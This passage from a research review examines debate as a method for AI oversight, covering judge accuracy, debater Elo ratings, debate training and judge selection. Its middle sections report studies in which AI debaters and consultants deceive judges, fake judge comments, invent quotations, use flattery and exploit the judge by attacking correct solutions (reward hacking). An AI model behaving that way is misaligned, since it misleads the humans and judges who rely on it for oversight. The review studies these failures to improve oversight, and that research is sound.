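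The debaters then met in a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping answers, so that neither debater benefited from having the easier side. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first one's predicted chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

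A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of their debates.

Each debater also received separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. These matter more for supervision because, when a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy depends on the difference between the two ratings. A model rated 200 points higher when defending the right answer should convince the judge of that answer about 76% of the time. If practice raised both ratings by 300 points, the judge's accuracy would not improve, even though the debates would be more impressive.

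In the tournament, debaters were generally more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When Khan and colleagues had each model debate a copy of itself on 400 other questions, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings. The pattern also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as judges, so it wasn't just an effect of selecting arguments that appealed to one judge.

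In consultancy, by contrast, selecting from more drafts helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, and accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggested that models trained to be helpful already argue well for right answers, so selection mainly improves their attempts at deception. Michael later pointed out that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which weakens this result. A judge that believes honest and dishonest consultants equally often can't do better than guessing.

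The tournament doesn't show which part of debating skill helped. The underlying model predicted a debater's rating better than the method of preparation did, and models differ in many ways. Stronger debaters also used longer quotes and more quotes that passed the quote checker, while weaker ones more often invented or repeated quotes. The ratings therefore partly measured the ability to copy a relevant passage accurately. The 2022 freelancers selected their quotes by highlighting the text, so they could not miscopy or invent them.

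The evidence from human judges is less clear. Their accuracy in static debate varied little across the trials before the main 2024 test, even though Khan and colleagues changed the models between trials. Each trial used new questions, which could have hidden a modest effect of debater skill.

The relationship looks weaker outside reading comprehension. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4, and reported in 2024 that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* interprets the same results as showing that judge accuracy did not increase with debaters' persuasiveness, and reports a similar outcome from a partial replication. It also reports some evidence that judges favour debaters built on models similar to themselves. If so, a debater's high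 rating partly reflects its similarity to the judge.

### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of 16 drafts is a mild form of optimisation because it can only select arguments the model was already likely to write, whereas training can teach the model new ones.

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on QuALITY with the story hidden from the judge. They had copies of a model debate each other and trained it with a version of direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely. They measured skill by how often a model beat versions of itself from other points in training. They also trained the judge to give calibrated probabilities, which dealt with the problem of a judge that believes almost every consultant. Judge accuracy increased as the debaters improved. According to Michael, a co-author, debate was the only procedure they tested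 in which stronger debaters significantly improved accuracy.

This is the closest test of whether skill explains the later results, and its findings support that explanation. The stories, verbatim quotes and hidden text were like those in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, and the improvement came from training rather than switching to a different model.

Two studies from 2026 trained models as both proposer and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge and no hidden text. They mainly tested whether training produced better solutions, rather than how accurately the judge decided.

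Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found that solutions improved during training. With a weak judge, they improved more when the proposer trained with a critic than when it trained without one. But in the longer of the two debate formats, the judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It would agree that a solution was correct, then attack it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The published curves come from a single training run for each procedure, and Wells and colleagues had put more work into the debate prompts than the comparison prompts.

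*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a better outcome from Google DeepMind. Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting fake comments from the judge, and its solutions became more convincing but less accurate. With a critic, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points).

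This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. The researchers concluded that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Even with the limit, training mostly kept the judge from getting worse, whereas Arnesen and colleagues found that training made their judge more accurate.

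*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether having a critic helps and whether a stronger critic helps more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions and many critiques of each. On programming problems, choosing the solution that a lone judge found most convincing lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this drop, but replacing it with the most damaging one made no measurable difference. With only 28 questions across three subjects, the study could have missed a small effect. The result fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic is useful when it can recognise a wrong answer better than the judge can, which is a different skill from being persuasive.

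### Persuasion without quotes

More skilled debaters clearly helped judges choose the correct answer on QuALITY when the judges couldn't see the story, but they did so much less reliably elsewhere. Quotes may explain the difference, because a program checks their wording against the story and the honest debater usually has better passages to choose from. Becoming better at finding and using quotes should therefore help the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

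The 2024 results can't confirm this, because Khan and colleagues tested debates without quotes only with GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16. Their test shows that quotes help the honest side, but not whether its advantage would still grow with debater skill if there were no quotes to check.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that being right does little by itself to make an argument more persuasive. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Arguing for the truth made the model more persuasive only when the participant was already confident in an answer. When participants did not learn the correct answers afterwards, they followed the model 48% of the time if it had always been wrong and 38%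 of the time if it had always been right.

In an experiment where people did learn the correct answers, they also relied more on model advisers (83%) than on human ones (65%). Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, and it works equally well for true and false answers.

These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy and provide little evidence about whether one could have exposed the false arguments. They are evidence against the idea that a more persuasive speaker naturally leads people to the truth. If more persuasive debaters do lead judges to the truth, it has to be because of what the opponent can show the judge.

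Having an opponent does not always protect the judge from being misled, either. When the Google DeepMind researchers weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, the critic learned to invent quotations and attribute them to the proposer's solution. The judge could have checked them against the solution, but the critic easily swayed it. Giving the proposer a chance to reply made the judge more reliable, although *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that the proposer resorted to capital letters and accusations. A quote checker like the one used in 2024 would have caught the invented quotations automatically.

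Human judges were also less accurate with the most capable debaters they have faced so far, in debates without a hidden text. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than GPT-4-Turbo, and people were right about 59% of the time after its debates, compared with 88% in 2024. The questions were very different and many of the participants started with false beliefs, so the gap doesn't measure the value of quotes. But it does show that a stronger model doesn't guarantee high accuracy when judges have little evidence they can verify.

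### What better debaters might have changed in 2022

The QuALITY evidence suggests that experienced debaters would have written more useful arguments than hurried freelancers. If the 2022 writers were between GPT-4 and the university debaters in skill, the six-point difference in judge accuracy between those two in 2023 suggests that experienced debaters would have raised accuracy by a few points.

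Much of that improvement might not have appeared in the results, because better debaters also choose better quotes, and the main comparison group in 2022 saw the quotes too. If a skilled debater had found the passage where Si Pond looks for celebrities in the Kudos Room, judges in both groups would have benefited.

The 2022 bonuses were several times higher for wrong answers, which may also have given writers a reason to spend more of their limited time on them. The 2023 scoring rule was the same for both sides.

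The debaters' low skill can't explain the null results by itself. GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023, but judges of its debates were right 78% of the time without seeing the story, compared with 60% for unaided judges on similar questions in 2024. Even weak debaters seem to help when the judge has no other information. In 2022, the arguments had to help judges who already had a searchable story and a set of well-chosen quotes, and nobody has tested whether the debaters of 2023 or 2024 could have done that.

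## Whether better selected or trained judges explain the change

The 2022 judges were crowdworkers and freelancers. The 2023 judges had months of practice, and the 2024 judges went through two weeks of training and screening. Each study drew its judges for debate and for the baseline from the same group, so a more able group should be more accurate in both. Better judges can therefore explain the change from a null result to a positive one only if their skill or training helps them more with debates than with the baseline.

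### How each study chose its judges

| | April 2022 | October 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 400 took a test, 249 passed | 144 applied, 32 joined the pilot | Not reported | 30 |
| Judges in the main study | 194 | 16 selected | 19 | 21 |
| Basis of selection | Ten reading questions | Writing, work experience, accuracy in the pilot | Mostly experience in competitive debate | Agreement with other judges, quality of explanations |
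| Practice beforehand | None required | The pilot | Pilots, and work as debaters | 48 exchanges, then seven trials |
| When judges learned the right answers | After every question | After every question | After every debate | Only in the first week of training |

The qualifying test in the April study was easy. Crowdworkers answered ten questions about five passages of no more than 184 words, and needed 90% to pass. But most of those who passed took the work seriously. About one task in ten was a disguised check with an obvious answer, for example because the argument for the wrong option came from a different question. The median judge got 88.9% of these checks right, and Parrish and colleagues excluded only 6.2% of workers for failing too many.

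For the October study, Parrish and colleagues were much more selective. They asked applicants for two short pieces of writing, including a persuasive story about a favourite fruit, and rated 56 of the 144 as strong. They hired the 32 of these with the most relevant experience, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After the pilot they kept the more accurate half, but arguments still did not help.

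This is the most direct evidence against selection as the explanation, but the experimenters ranked the pilot judges by the answers they gave with the story open. That favours people who are good at searching a text, who need arguments less and may not be the best at weighing them.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues wanted to choose judges without using the right answers to hard questions, since people supervising a more capable system would not have those answers. In the first week, candidates judged 24 exchanges on easy questions about articles from the online magazine Slate and saw the right answer each time. In the second week, they judged 24 exchanges on hard questions about stories and saw no answers. The researchers then dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other candidates and everyone whose written explanations they rated as poor. They later found that ranking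 the candidates by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

Agreement works as a substitute for accuracy only when most judges are right. If a dishonest debater fooled the majority, selecting judges by agreement would remove the ones who were not fooled.

### Practice and feedback

Judges in the April study saw the right answer after every question, but they improved only slightly. Among those who judged at least 50 questions in a condition, accuracy rose by about four percentage points between the first ten questions and the last ten. The gain was similar in all three conditions, including the one where judges saw only the story, so they seem to have become better at the task in general rather than at using arguments.

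The 2023 judges got more help. Besides seeing the right answer after each debate, they met to review the exchanges that had gone wrong. Michael and colleagues list some of the advice from these meetings, which told judges to ask a consultant to extend particular quotes, to put their own version of the opposing case to the consultant, and not to trust someone just for being responsive.

The meetings also included coaching for the people trying to deceive the judges. One tip for dishonest consultants was to say that the text contained no evidence for the opposite answer. Because both groups were learning at the same time, the results can't show how much the judges' training helped.

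The 2024 judges reached 88% in debate with far less feedback. They had seen the right answers to only 24 questions, 12 of them with debates. They then made about 110 judgements each in the trials before the main test, without learning whether they were right. Their accuracy in static debates was already at least 86% in the first trial, so this practice seems to have added little, although changes in the questions and debaters could hide some improvement.

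Feedback can't explain the change, because the judges in both null studies received it throughout. The week of training may still have mattered. The April judges had no comparable introduction to debates, while every group in 2024 had one.

The evidence that judges can learn to use debates comes from experiments in which language models were the judges. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, training improved a judge that read arguments but did not improve one that judged without them. Khan and colleagues found that showing GPT-4-Turbo up to four past debates with the right answers raised its accuracy by about six percentage points, but the same examples did not help GPT-3.5.

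GPT-3.5 was also trained on 569 examples from the 2023 human debates. Training it to give only the right answer improved its judging, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse. People may have less to gain from training, since they judged the 2024 debates better than any of the models.

### Distrust and effort

Of the 91 judges in the April study who answered the survey, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they distrusted and ignored them. Some of the 21 had ignored them from the start, and others gave up after the arguments misled them. Parrish and colleagues could not classify the other 19. They thought distrust was a logical response to arguments that are misleading half the time, but had not intended judges to ignore the arguments altogether.

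This much distrust could not have hidden a large benefit. If 23% of judges ignored the arguments and the rest gained five points from them, the average gain would still have been nearly four points, about three times the standard error of the comparison. Judges who distrusted the arguments were also no more or less accurate than the others in any condition.

The later judges spent much more time on each verdict. Khan and colleagues report over a thousand hours of judging. If this covers all 6,476 judgements they collected, the average was more than nine minutes each. Judges in the April 2022 study spent a median of 57 seconds when they had arguments. The 2024 judges also had to explain every verdict in writing. Both positive studies paid by the hour, so judges had no reason to rush.

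Effort is therefore a more plausible explanation than ability for the April result. It explains the October result less well, because those judges had passed a demanding selection and had up to five minutes for each of two judgements.

### How much judges differ

Judges in the April 2022 experiment varied widely in accuracy, though some of this variation was luck. Parrish and colleagues compared people who had judged as few as ten questions in each condition. With ten questions, the score of someone who is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

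Some of the variation between people was real, because those who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others. The highest correlation, 0.43, was between the condition with only the story and the one with quotes and arguments. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the best judges were good at working out which words to search for.

In 2023, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. These figures probably exaggerate the differences between judges, because the 19 judges averaged only eight debates each. A judge who is right 84% of the time will get all eight right about a quarter of the time.

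Luck is a less likely explanation for the top two judges' records. If each judged 18 debates, a judge of average skill would have had a 5% chance of getting them all right. At most eight people could have judged that many, so two perfect records would occur by chance in at most about one study in 20.

The statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted gives a better idea of how much skill mattered. For a judge in human debates, it has the form

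ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.8 + u,

where p is the chance of a correct verdict and u is the judge's skill relative to the average. The estimated variance of u is 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. An average judge is right 86% of the time, a judge one standard deviation better 90%, and a judge two standard deviations better, roughly the best of 19, about 94%.

For consultancy, the model subtracts 0.7 from the right-hand side. This gives an accuracy of 75% for an average judge and 82% for a judge one standard deviation better. The better judge is more accurate with both procedures, but debate's lead shrinks from 11 points with the average judge to eight with the better one. This partly follows from the form of the model, since accuracy has less room to rise as it approaches 100%. Still, if the model is roughly right, better judges would reduce debate's advantage over consultancy.

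The 2024 results also suggest that a good judge matters more when there is no opponent to point out what the consultant has left out. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy, mainly because judges differed so much in how well they resisted dishonest consultants. Some of that variation must be chance, since each judge faced only about 11 dishonest consultants and one more mistake lowered a judge's score by nine points. Twelve of the 16 judges surveyed said debates were easier to judge than consultancies.

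Good judges were not enough to produce the highest accuracy. After the main test, Khan and colleagues had human judges from the same project judge debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The judges were less accurate than in any of the earlier experiments with GPT-4 models.

### Combining judges

The accuracies of 84% and 88% are for individual verdicts, so pooling several judges' opinions does not explain the change. Pooling could still make debate more reliable in practice. Khan and colleagues tried taking the most confident judge's answer, a simple majority, and two kinds of confidence-weighted vote. All four methods improved accuracy in both debate and consultancy. The weighted votes did best, with accuracies of 95% to 98% in debate.

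Pooling votes works best when judges make different mistakes. If six judges were each right 88% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote with ties broken at random would be right 98.6% of the time. The 2024 votes came close to this, probably because each judge had read a different transcript.

In their April 2022 study, Parrish and colleagues had three people judge each pair of arguments, and the arguments gave no advantage even by majority vote. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and took the majority of several verdicts on the same transcript. Three votes were enough to raise accuracy in debate by four points, but in consultancy extra votes lowered it by up to half a point. A judge persuaded by a dishonest consultant mostly gives the same wrong answer when asked again.

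Weighting votes by confidence helps only if confident judges are right more often, as they were in the 2024 study and in Carro and colleagues' debates about little-known science.

### Judges who begin with an opinion

The judges in the QuALITY studies know nothing about the story, so they have no opinion to defend. People who supervise an AI system will often have one, if only the belief that the system is usually right. This can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people checked the answers of a model they knew was usually, but not always, right.

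In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first answer, chatted with a language model and answered again. Half of them also read two arguments from a model before the chat, one for each option, much like the arguments of April 2022. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

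| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
| People after the chat, without arguments | 69% |
| People after the chat, with arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Judging by the intervals reported for the two groups, the true effect could range from a loss of about two points to a gain of about ten. The arguments made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer and more accurate when that answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this last comparison. As in April, untrained judges read one argument per side and had another source to consult, so we can't tell from this result whether the judges or the format limited the gain.

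Accuracy in the experiment was only weakly correlated with scores on tests of numeracy (0.25) and syllogisms (0.15), and not significantly correlated with scores on two other reasoning tests, so choosing judges by such tests would probably not help much. Telling a random half of the participants about a £6 bonus had no significant effect. But the bonus depended on whether the model they had chatted with became more accurate by imitating their questions, so this is weak evidence about the effect of paying judges for correct answers.

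The second experiment used more committed people. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had worked promptly and conscientiously on a short version of the task, and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written.

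Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19). Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Choosing committed people and having each do about 16 hours of research was therefore not enough to beat accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

Nobody in the second experiment saw a debate. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), limits its null results to simple methods and says that the researchers did not test debates of several rounds. Prior opinions also can't explain why the QuALITY results changed, since none of the four studies used judges who had them. But such opinions are a reason to doubt that 88% accuracy would carry over to judges who know which answer a usually reliable system prefers.

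### What a test of judge training would need

Better judges may explain part of the high accuracy in the later studies, but they probably explain little of debate's lead over the baseline. The October study used carefully selected judges and found no benefit from debate, and in the 2023 model, more skilled judges gain less from debate than less skilled ones.

None of the four QuALITY studies assigned judges to training at random, so this conclusion rests on indirect evidence. A direct test would train a random half of the judges and have everyone judge both debates and the baseline. If accuracy is around 80% and training adds five points more to debate than to the baseline, the experiment would need about 8,000 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than Khan and colleagues collected in total. About 2,000 would be enough for a difference of ten points,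 the size of debate's entire lead over consultancy in 2023 and 2024.
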